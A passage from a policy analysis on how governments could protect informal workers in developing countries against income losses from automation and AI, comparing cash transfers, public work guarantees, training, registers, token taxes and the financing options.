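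Bolsa Família does not cover people whose income falls from decent to modest. A translator whose earnings drop from R$4,000 to R$1,500 a month is still far above the program's limit of R$218 per person if she lives alone.

### Public work at a set wage

A government can also offer work instead of cash and let people decide whether they need it. India did this with a 2005 law that entitled every rural household to up to 100 days of manual work a year, at a wage the government set. Typical projects were roads, ponds and irrigation channels. If officials did not provide work within 15 days of a request, they owed the applicant an allowance.

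Public work can reach people who have no employment record because, when the wage is low, only people with poor alternatives want the job. Suppose a woman earns ₹300 a day weeding, and the public wage is ₹250. She has no reason to apply while farmers want her. Then a tractor takes over the tilling, there are fewer weeds, and the best work she can find pays ₹100, so she applies. A shopkeeper who clears ₹500 a day does not. Nobody has to ask the weeder what she lost, when, or whether a machine caused it. If farmers need her again, she leaves without anyone having to review her claim.

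The wage therefore screens applicants, as a dismissal letter does in unemployment insurance. If it is too high, people leave ordinary jobs and officials have to ration places, but if it is too low, the scheme helps few people. The weeder gains ₹150 a day rather than ₹250 because she gives up other work. People who are frail or who care for small children all day may be unable to take part.

Public work can also raise pay outside the scheme. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023) studied a reform that made payments under the Indian scheme more reliable in Andhra Pradesh, where the state introduced it in randomly chosen areas first. Incomes in poor households rose by about 14 per cent, and 86 per cent of the gain came from outside the scheme. Private employers had to offer more once workers had a dependable alternative, and private employment also rose. Landowners' returns fell. Simon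 Franklin and colleagues (2024) estimated that a full rollout of a similar scheme in Addis Ababa would raise private wages by 18.6 per cent, so public work can raise private wages in cities too.

The Indian scheme never met all the demand for work. Puja Dutta, Rinku Murgai, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle (2012) found that 44 per cent of the rural households that wanted work in 2009–10 did not get it, and shortages were worse in some of the poorest states. Households that took part usually got about 50 days a year, half the promised maximum.

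In December 2025 India replaced the 2005 law with the Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin) Act, which took effect on 1 July 2026. The government justified the change by citing rising incomes and wider digital access in villages (Press Information Bureau). Eligible rural households can now get up to 125 days of unskilled work if their adults ask for it, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*. Applicants still do not have to prove that they have lost a job.

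The financing has changed more than the entitlement:

| | 2005 law | 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum days per household | 100 | 125 |
| Who pays the wages | Central government | Usually 60 per cent central, 40 per cent state |
| Central budget | Rises with demand | Set by a formula for each state |
| Farming season | Work available all year | States pause work for up to 60 days at sowing and harvest |

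A state that spends its whole allocation must pay for extra work itself, which gives poor states a reason to turn people away. The seasonal pause protects farmers' supply of labour, but a woman who has lost her weeding work to a tractor might find public work closed in the weeks when she used to earn most. The law also brings in face recognition (Vision IAS's *Viksit Bharat* (2026)) and AI-based fraud detection (*Viksit Bharat 2047*). Both could repeat the errors of 2022–23 if workers have no quick way to correct a mistake. It is too early to evaluate the new scheme.

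### Cost and the size of the payments

Brazil spent about 4 per cent of its GDP on emergency aid in 2020, far more than most governments could spend every year. Standing programmes cost much less. India's central budget for the new work scheme, for example, is ₹957 billion for 2026–27, roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of GDP.

South Africa's Treasury says that complying with the High Court ruling could cost up to R139 billion a year, and that the ruling assumes about 18 million eligible people (allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*). At R370 a month, 18 million people would cost about R80 billion a year, so the Treasury's figure must assume a larger grant, more recipients, or both. Even R80 billion is about twice the current cost of paying 9 million recipients. The Treasury's concern is reasonable, but a faulty income check is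 a poor way to decide how much to spend.

When governments keep the cost down, the payments are often too small to replace a livelihood. South Africa's grant rose by only R20 in its first four years, so inflation cut its value (Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Where social and economic justice meet*). It pays less than half of what the official statistics office considers enough for food alone. Togo's payments were also small, which partly explains why they improved food security only slightly.

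Narrow targeting pays each recipient more but misses more people. Togo's rural budget was $4 million, and 154,238 people had registered. An equal split would give each person about $26, while paying only the poorest 29 per cent would give each recipient about $89. Aiken and colleagues found that every targeting method they modelled could do more good than equal payments, provided the government chose the right number of recipients. They did not count the time people spend applying, or the anger of those the algorithm turns down when neighbours with the same income are paid.

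Research suggests that cash does not generally discourage work, as critics also fear it does. Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna, Gabriel Kreindler and Benjamin Olken (2017) reanalysed randomised trials of seven government cash programmes in six developing countries and found no systematic fall in work. In Brazil, François Gerard, Joana Naritomi and Joana Silva (2021) found that formal employment rose where a large expansion of Bolsa Família added more families, probably because recipients spent the money locally. Timothy Köhler and Haroon Bhorat (2021) found that people on South Africa's grant were more active in the labour market than similar people without it, although more active people may have been more likely to apply.

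### Does training lead to new work?

Cash and public works don't teach displaced workers a new trade, so governments often promise training as well, but the evidence from poor and middle-income countries is discouraging. David McKenzie (2017) reviewed randomised trials of vocational training and found that it raised employment by about 2 percentage points on average. At that rate, a course that costs $1,000 per trainee would cost around $50,000 for each extra person in work.

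Results vary between trials:

| Trial | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia, Attanasio, Kugler and Meghir (2011) | Poor young people in cities | Women's earnings up about 20 per cent, little gain for men |
| Turkey, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2016) | Unemployed adults and young people | Almost no effect on employment, and a small gain in job quality that faded within three years |
| Uganda, Alfonsi and colleagues (2020) | Disadvantaged young people | Higher employment and earnings, lasting for years after vocational courses |

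The Colombian courses included placements with firms. In Uganda, trainees received certificates that other employers recognised, which helped them find new work when a job ended. Workers whom firms had trained informally had an early advantage but lost it. Courses therefore seem to be useful when firms are involved or when workers get proof of their skills. RenovAção, the retraining project for cane cutters in São Paulo, had the industry's backing but far too few places.

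Cash can sometimes help people start a new trade. Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez (2014) studied a Ugandan programme that gave groups of young people about $400 per person to learn a trade and buy tools. Four years later, their earnings were 38 per cent higher than those of similar groups that had applied but received no money. After nine years, the groups without grants had largely caught up.

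Nearly all of these trials studied young people at the start of their working lives. A 50-year-old porter has fewer years to recover the cost of a course, may not read well, and cannot stop earning for six months to attend it. None of the trials selected people because they had lost work to a machine.

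## How could AI transition policy reach informal workers?

Many plans for AI and work also put retraining first. Governments, international bodies and AI companies published a series of these plans in 2025 and 2026, and most start with people who could lose a formal job. India's government made a plan specifically for informal workers, but it aims mainly to make them more productive.

### What the proposals offer people without formal jobs

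The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* contains one of the most detailed plans. It would give workers social protection accounts that they keep when they change employer, switch platforms or work for themselves. Some countries might add a guaranteed minimum level of assistance. Support would expand automatically when data show that an occupation or industry is losing work.

Informal workers would be covered late, however. The World Bank advises governments to extend cover first to formal employees, larger firms and major platforms, where administration is strongest, and then to the workers most exposed to AI. Exposure scores are highest for office jobs, so porters and weeders would have low priority under both criteria. The order is practical because a state can only enrol people it can find. But Henry Morgenthau made a similar argument to Congress in 1935, and farm and domestic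 workers then waited decades for unemployment insurance.

The *World Social Report 2026* (2026), from the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA), treats AI as one of several current changes, along with climate change and ageing. According to Global Issues' *AI, green energy and economic transitions risk leaving vulnerable communities behind* (2026), the department wants governments to pay for continuous training and affordable internet access. Those measures would do little for a 50-year-old porter, and the ILO's proposals are more relevant to him. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reports that the ILO wants cover for the self-employed, farm workers, domestic workers and people in very small businesses.

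A blog post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, goes further than the World Bank. It proposes funding health cover, pensions and unemployment support entirely from broad taxes instead of payroll contributions, much as Santiago Levy proposed for Mexico. It cites Brazil's Bolsa Família, Indonesia's social security reforms and Rwanda's community health insurance as successes. None of these is an unemployment benefit, so they show that tax money can reach informal workers but not that it can replace their lost earnings.

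*AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025), from the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, proposes a national mission, Digital ShramSetu, to bring AI and other new technology to the country's 490 million informal workers. It describes what life might be like for a few of them by 2035. Samar, a carpenter who reads with difficulty, applies for benefits by talking to his phone in his own dialect. Bindu, a home health aide, has a digital record of her past jobs and a contract that pays her automatically at set stages of the work.

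The plan also aims to extend social security from 48 per cent of informal workers now to 80 per cent in 2035 and everyone in 2047. The benefits it names are pensions, health insurance and paid leave. It lists five challenges facing informal workers, such as low productivity and limited access to markets, but not the loss of work to machines. Yet some of its tools could cause that loss. Rekha, a farmer in Odisha, gets affordable automation that makes her work less exhausting. If she used to hire women to help, they could lose work just as Indian weeders did.

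AI companies wrote their policy proposals mainly for the United States. OpenAI released its proposals on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes benefits not tied to an employer, a public investment fund for all citizens, and cash, training and wage insurance that expand once disruption passes a set threshold. None of the 20 short descriptions mentions informal workers, although one suggests direct support for people who care for others. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents the ideas as a starting point for discussion.

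Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published a framework with three levels of response, triggered mainly by the US unemployment rate. The labeller in Fresno, who was losing her work to software, would fare as follows:

| US unemployment | Main support proposed | What the labeller could get |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 per cent | Investment accounts, insurance against lower pay in a new job, training grants | Perhaps an account, later, and a training place |
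| About 10 per cent | Longer unemployment insurance, and relief for people who have used it up or cannot find a first job | Probably nothing more, because she had no insurance to use up |
| Above historical peaks | Wider relief, including for the underemployed and people who never qualified for insurance | Monthly relief |

The labeller would therefore have to wait for a national catastrophe to get what the payroll clerk gets at once. Anthropic does recommend watching underemployment and wages as well as unemployment, and urges all countries to build identity and payment systems now. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also suggested a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. That income would reach the labeller without any record of her work, but he too reserved it for the most severe scenario.

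### Five ways to reach people with no job to lose

| Option | What sets it off | Who pays | Record it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits that follow the person | The worker loses work, falls ill or retires | Workers, the state, sometimes employers or platforms | An identity number and an account |
| A standing register with transfers that expand | Incomes fall in a district or trade | Taxpayers, or donors in poor countries | An entry made before the loss |
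| A levy on platforms or AI services | Each sale brings in money, but something else must show who lost work | Buyers, platforms or AI companies | The seller's bills, and a list of people to pay |
| A public work guarantee | A worker asks for work | Taxpayers | Proof of identity and residence |
| A seat in AI policy | A government plans to buy, subsidise or regulate AI | The government, at small cost | A membership list or an election |

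These options can work together. For example, a levy can raise money for the people a register identifies.

### Accounts and work records that people keep

An account that follows a worker from job to job protects her only if it has money in it, and most informal workers can save very little. Governments can add to what workers save. The World Bank notes that Costa Rica pays part of self-employed people's pension contributions and that Thailand subsidises premiums for informal workers, but both schemes are for old age. To cover lost work, the account would need a shared fund behind it, like Chile's, and nearly all the money for the poorest workers would have to come from taxes.

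A portable work record could also help workers prove a loss of income. If Bindu's clients signed a digital record of each job, she could show an official that her earnings had halved. But this depends on the client, and a family that pays a carer in cash to avoid contributions has good reason not to sign. NITI Aayog lists employers, training institutes and the government as issuers of such records, and its scheme would probably work best for people with institutional clients, such as clinics. For others, a record of digital payments received might be enough, since it needs no signature.

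### A register that pays more people when incomes fall

Kenya already has a programme of this kind for drought. Its Hunger Safety Net Programme registered nearly every household in four dry northern counties in advance and regularly pays about 100,000 of them. When satellite images show severe drought, it also pays other registered households, without asking them to apply.

The World Bank suggests triggers for AI transition policy such as a jump in unemployment claims within an occupation, an unusual fall in an industry's employment, or signs that firms in exposed industries are automating. Unemployment claims would miss informal workers entirely. A government could instead track earnings through phone surveys, app payments or the rates contractors pay per page or per shirt. For example, monthly calls to 400 taxi drivers in a city could detect a 25% fall in their average takings.

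A drought hits everyone in a district at once, but software can take work from a few people in many places, so some losses would be too scattered to set off any trigger. People on the register should therefore be able to report a fall in income at any time, as Brazilian families can, and the trigger should only release more money and staff. The trigger also doesn't need to require proof that AI caused the fall, because a driver who has lost a quarter of his fares needs help whether they went to driverless cars or to laid-off clerks who have started driving.

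AI could help spot such losses faster, but it is not yet good at determining who is poor. The World Bank describes algorithms that use phone data as "not yet a solution" for identifying poor people, after problems in Bangladesh. It also warns that remote communities in several African countries lost benefits when digital systems had no network coverage or when nobody corrected the algorithm's mistakes.

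### Charges on platforms and AI services

Levies on rides and deliveries already pay for accident cover in some places, and several proposals would extend such levies to AI. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, which sellers would add at the point of sale. Tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies usually measure and bill use. Anthropic lists a similar levy, measured by tokens, computing power or revenue, among options to study if disruption becomes extreme, along with higher taxes on capital gains and consumption. The World Bank suggests fees on platforms and large firms that gain from AI, but would tie them to retraining rather than income replacement.

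Economists often object that such a tax makes a useful tool more expensive for everyone. A shopkeeper who uses AI to answer customers would pay it, and so would a company that uses AI to replace its call centre. A low rate with an exemption for small users would limit the harm but raise less money.

The businesses that pay a token tax may not be the ones whose technology displaces informal workers. Indian weeders lost work when farmers adopted tractors, which contain no billable AI, so a token tax would raise nothing from that change. Money can also go unspent when nobody knows whom to pay, as happened with India's building levy.

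### Guaranteed public work

Workers can use a work guarantee without proving they lost a job, but the kind of work offered limits who benefits. Digging ponds does not suit a 55-year-old translator, and a rural scheme does not help a porter in a city.

A job guarantee could offer a wider choice of work by including care jobs. Both AI companies want governments to expand care work because they expect it to survive automation longer than most jobs. Anthropic proposes higher relief payments for displaced people who take jobs in child care, elder care and other fields with shortages. South Africa has included home-based carers and child-care workers in its public works programme since 2004. A guarantee that paid people to care for the elderly could employ women who had lost cleaning jobs, and would give them an employer on record.

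Care work, however, does not fit easily into a work guarantee, because people can leave the scheme when private work returns. That is harmless on a road project but bad for a frail person who needs the same carer every morning. A government would probably need a permanent core of carers, with workers from the scheme doing tasks such as cooking and transport.

### A say in AI policy

The expert council behind India's plan for informal workers has eight members. They include executives from Salesforce, Microsoft Research and Deloitte, a lawyer, a foundation head and two government officials, but nobody from a union or an informal workers' organisation. The researchers interviewed workers for the plan, which can reveal the difficulties they face but doesn't give them a vote on its proposals.

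Giving informal workers a seat in policy discussions would cost little and could change what governments buy. When Pune modernised its rubbish collection, its waste pickers were organised enough to get the work themselves. OpenAI's list of proposals also includes giving workers a formal say in how employers use AI, but workers without an employer would need that say at city or national level.

Governments sometimes ask whom informal workers' organisations represent, since few domestic workers, for example, belong to one. One answer is to let workers elect their representatives. India's 2014 law on street vendors requires that elected vendors hold at least 40 per cent of the seats on each town's vending committee. A city that planned to license driverless taxis could use its existing licence records to set up a similar committee of drivers.

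### What two schemes would cost

Suppose a country has 20 million workers, 16 million of them informal, and automation halves the incomes of 5 per cent of both formal and informal workers for six months. That affects 200,000 formal and 800,000 informal workers. If they all keep some work, the unemployment rate does not rise, so a policy triggered by rising unemployment would not start.

The government could help them in two ways:

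- Unemployment insurance covers partial losses and pays half the lost wage, or $100 a month. Seven in ten of the affected formal workers have enough contributions and claim.
- An open transfer pays $40 a month, about half of what an informal worker has lost. Anyone on a register can claim if she declares an income below $100 a month and lives or works where incomes have fallen. Six in ten of the affected informal workers receive it. One in three of all recipients was already poor and has lost nothing.

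Running either scheme adds 10 per cent to the cost.

| | Unemployment insurance | Open transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Affected formal workers reached | 140,000 of 200,000 | None, as they still earn $200 |
| Affected informal workers reached | None | 480,000 of 800,000 |
| Other people paid | None | 240,000 |
| Total cost | $92 million | $190 million |
| Share of national output | 0.09% | 0.19% |
| Cost per affected person reached | $660 | $396 |

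The transfer costs about twice as much and reaches more than three times as many of the people who lost income. Running both would reach 62 per cent of them for $282 million.

The result is sensitive to how many people sign up. At rural Togo's sign-up rate of about 29 per cent, the transfer would reach about 230,000 affected workers and cost $91 million, about the same as the insurance.

The cost is even more sensitive to the trigger. Suppose the government cannot tell where incomes have fallen and opens the transfer to everyone who earns less than $100. If half of all informal workers qualify and claim, the bill is $2.1 billion for six months. That is 2.1 per cent of annual output, compared with the 3.7 per cent that lower-middle-income countries spend on all social protection, according to the World Bank. The extra money would still go to poor people. A trigger saves most of it, but it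 does so by refusing a woman who has always earned $80 while paying a driver in a neighbouring district whose earnings have just fallen to $75.

### Does AI make reform more urgent?

The Center for Global Development post argues that the case for reform does not depend on AI. Even without AI, developing countries are on course to create about 800 million fewer jobs than they need over the next decade. Earlier warnings about automation often proved exaggerated. For example, the number of bank tellers in the United States kept rising for two decades after cash machines arrived.

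On this view, a government that would not act for informal workers in 2010 has no new reason to act now. The view has some merit, since most of the options above predate modern AI, and a porter who lost his job to a conveyor belt needed them just as much.

The main argument on the other side is that these systems take years to build, as Rwanda's savings scheme did. The World Bank points out that Togo could pay people within weeks in 2020 because mobile money was already common there. Xinhua's *UN report urges social inclusion amid rapid global transformation* (2026) reports a UN estimate that delaying investment in social protection by ten years could cost a country 12 per cent of its output, compared with investing early. That estimate covers social protection in general, so it supports early investment but provides little evidence about AI.

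Registration also costs less than benefits. If it cost $5 a person, the country in the example could register all 16 million informal workers for $80 million, less than half the cost of one round of transfers. Even if AI changed little, the register would be useful in a flood or a recession. A government that waited until incomes fell would have to register people during the crisis, when false claims are hardest to check.

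But a register does not protect anyone by itself, and it goes out of date. India's e-Shram register of informal workers had about 300 million entries by 2025, and NITI Aayog calls the effect of this and similar schemes uneven. People have little reason to report a new address or a lower income if nothing follows. A small regular benefit, such as a child allowance, would give them one. The older case for reform and the case based on AI therefore lead to much the same first step, and AI mainly strengthens the argument for taking it before people agree on the rest.

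### Who loses if benefits leave the payroll?

Three groups stand to lose from a universal scheme, according to the Center for Global Development post. Members of public-sector unions have better pensions and severance terms than the scheme would offer. Other formal workers have paid contributions for years and expect the benefits they paid for. The agencies that run social insurance depend on payroll contributions for their work. The gains would be spread over millions of informal workers, who are mostly unorganised.

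Formal workers would resist replacing unemployment insurance with the open transfer. In the example, a clerk whose wage fell from $400 to $200 would get nothing instead of $100 a month in benefits. She would vote against the change even if she wanted the juice seller to get something.

One way to avoid this problem is to leave existing benefits alone and add a tax-financed layer underneath. Indonesia did this with health insurance. Formal workers and their employers still contribute, and the state pays the premiums of nearly 100 million poorer people. But contributions still make formal hiring more expensive, which is the problem that moving benefits off the payroll was meant to solve. A government could gradually reduce that cost by paying for health cover from taxes and lowering contributions to match, while protecting pensions that people have already earned.

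AI might also make some secure jobs less secure. The World Bank estimates that the state provides 15 to 30 per cent of formal jobs in many emerging economies, and much of this work, such as data entry and record keeping, is highly exposed to AI. Civil servants who expect to lose their jobs may come to value benefits that do not depend on those jobs. Or they may defend their severance terms harder than before, as British dockers did when containers arrived.

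### Who pays in countries that import AI?

Ortiz (2026), in *AI Will Destabilize Jobs, the Middle Class and the Welfare State*, warns that AI will drain the tax revenue that pays for hospitals, schools and pensions. The problem is worse for countries that buy their AI from abroad. If a company in Nairobi replaces its call-centre staff with an American model, Kenya loses the income tax and social security contributions on their wages, and most of the developer's profit is taxable elsewhere.

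The AI companies' proposals do not solve this. Revenue from a US tax on AI companies, of the kind Amodei suggested, would go to the US Treasury, and the investment accounts that Anthropic recommends are for Americans. No government has offered to share such revenue with the countries where the companies' customers or the displaced workers live.

Importing countries can tax sales instead of profits, because a sale takes place where the customer is, but special taxes on foreign digital companies have led to trade disputes. India dropped its levies on them in 2024 and 2025, and Canada cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025 to keep trade talks with the United States going. Value added tax (VAT) is less likely to cause disputes because it applies equally to domestic sellers, and many countries, including Kenya, already charge it on foreign digital services.

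A tax on AI alone would not raise much at first. If firms and households in the example country spent $200 million a year on AI, a 5 per cent surcharge would raise $10 million, about a twentieth of the cost of the open transfer. For the surcharge to cover the whole transfer, they would have to spend $3.8 billion a year on AI, almost 4 per cent of national output.

For now, the money would have to come from somewhere else. The World Bank suggests redirecting subsidies for fossil fuels, farming and fishing, which it puts at 8 per cent of the world's output. Its study *Detox Development* (2023), the source of that figure, counts about $1.25 trillion in direct subsidies and more than $6 trillion in pollution and other damage that prices leave out. Most of the total is therefore not cash that could be redirected. Taxing the damage could raise money, but it would also raise fuel prices for informal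 workers such as taxi drivers and farmers. Existing cash transfers are a smaller source. The Bank's *State of Social Protection Report 2025* estimates that redirecting them to the poor could supply nearly half the money needed to cover the poorest 20 per cent of people.

Aid could pay the initial costs. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, calls for European development aid to support portable benefits and unemployment assistance for people without standard jobs. Borrowing is harder because, according to Global Issues, nearly half of the world's poorest countries are in debt distress or at high risk of it.

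In the example country, if a 16 per cent VAT brings in 5 per cent of output, raising the rate by about 0.6 of a percentage point would cover the transfer in a year when it was needed. Informal workers would pay part of the increase when they bought taxed goods, but the average recipient would still gain. Six months of payments come to $240, while someone who spends $1,800 a year would pay at most about $11 in extra tax.
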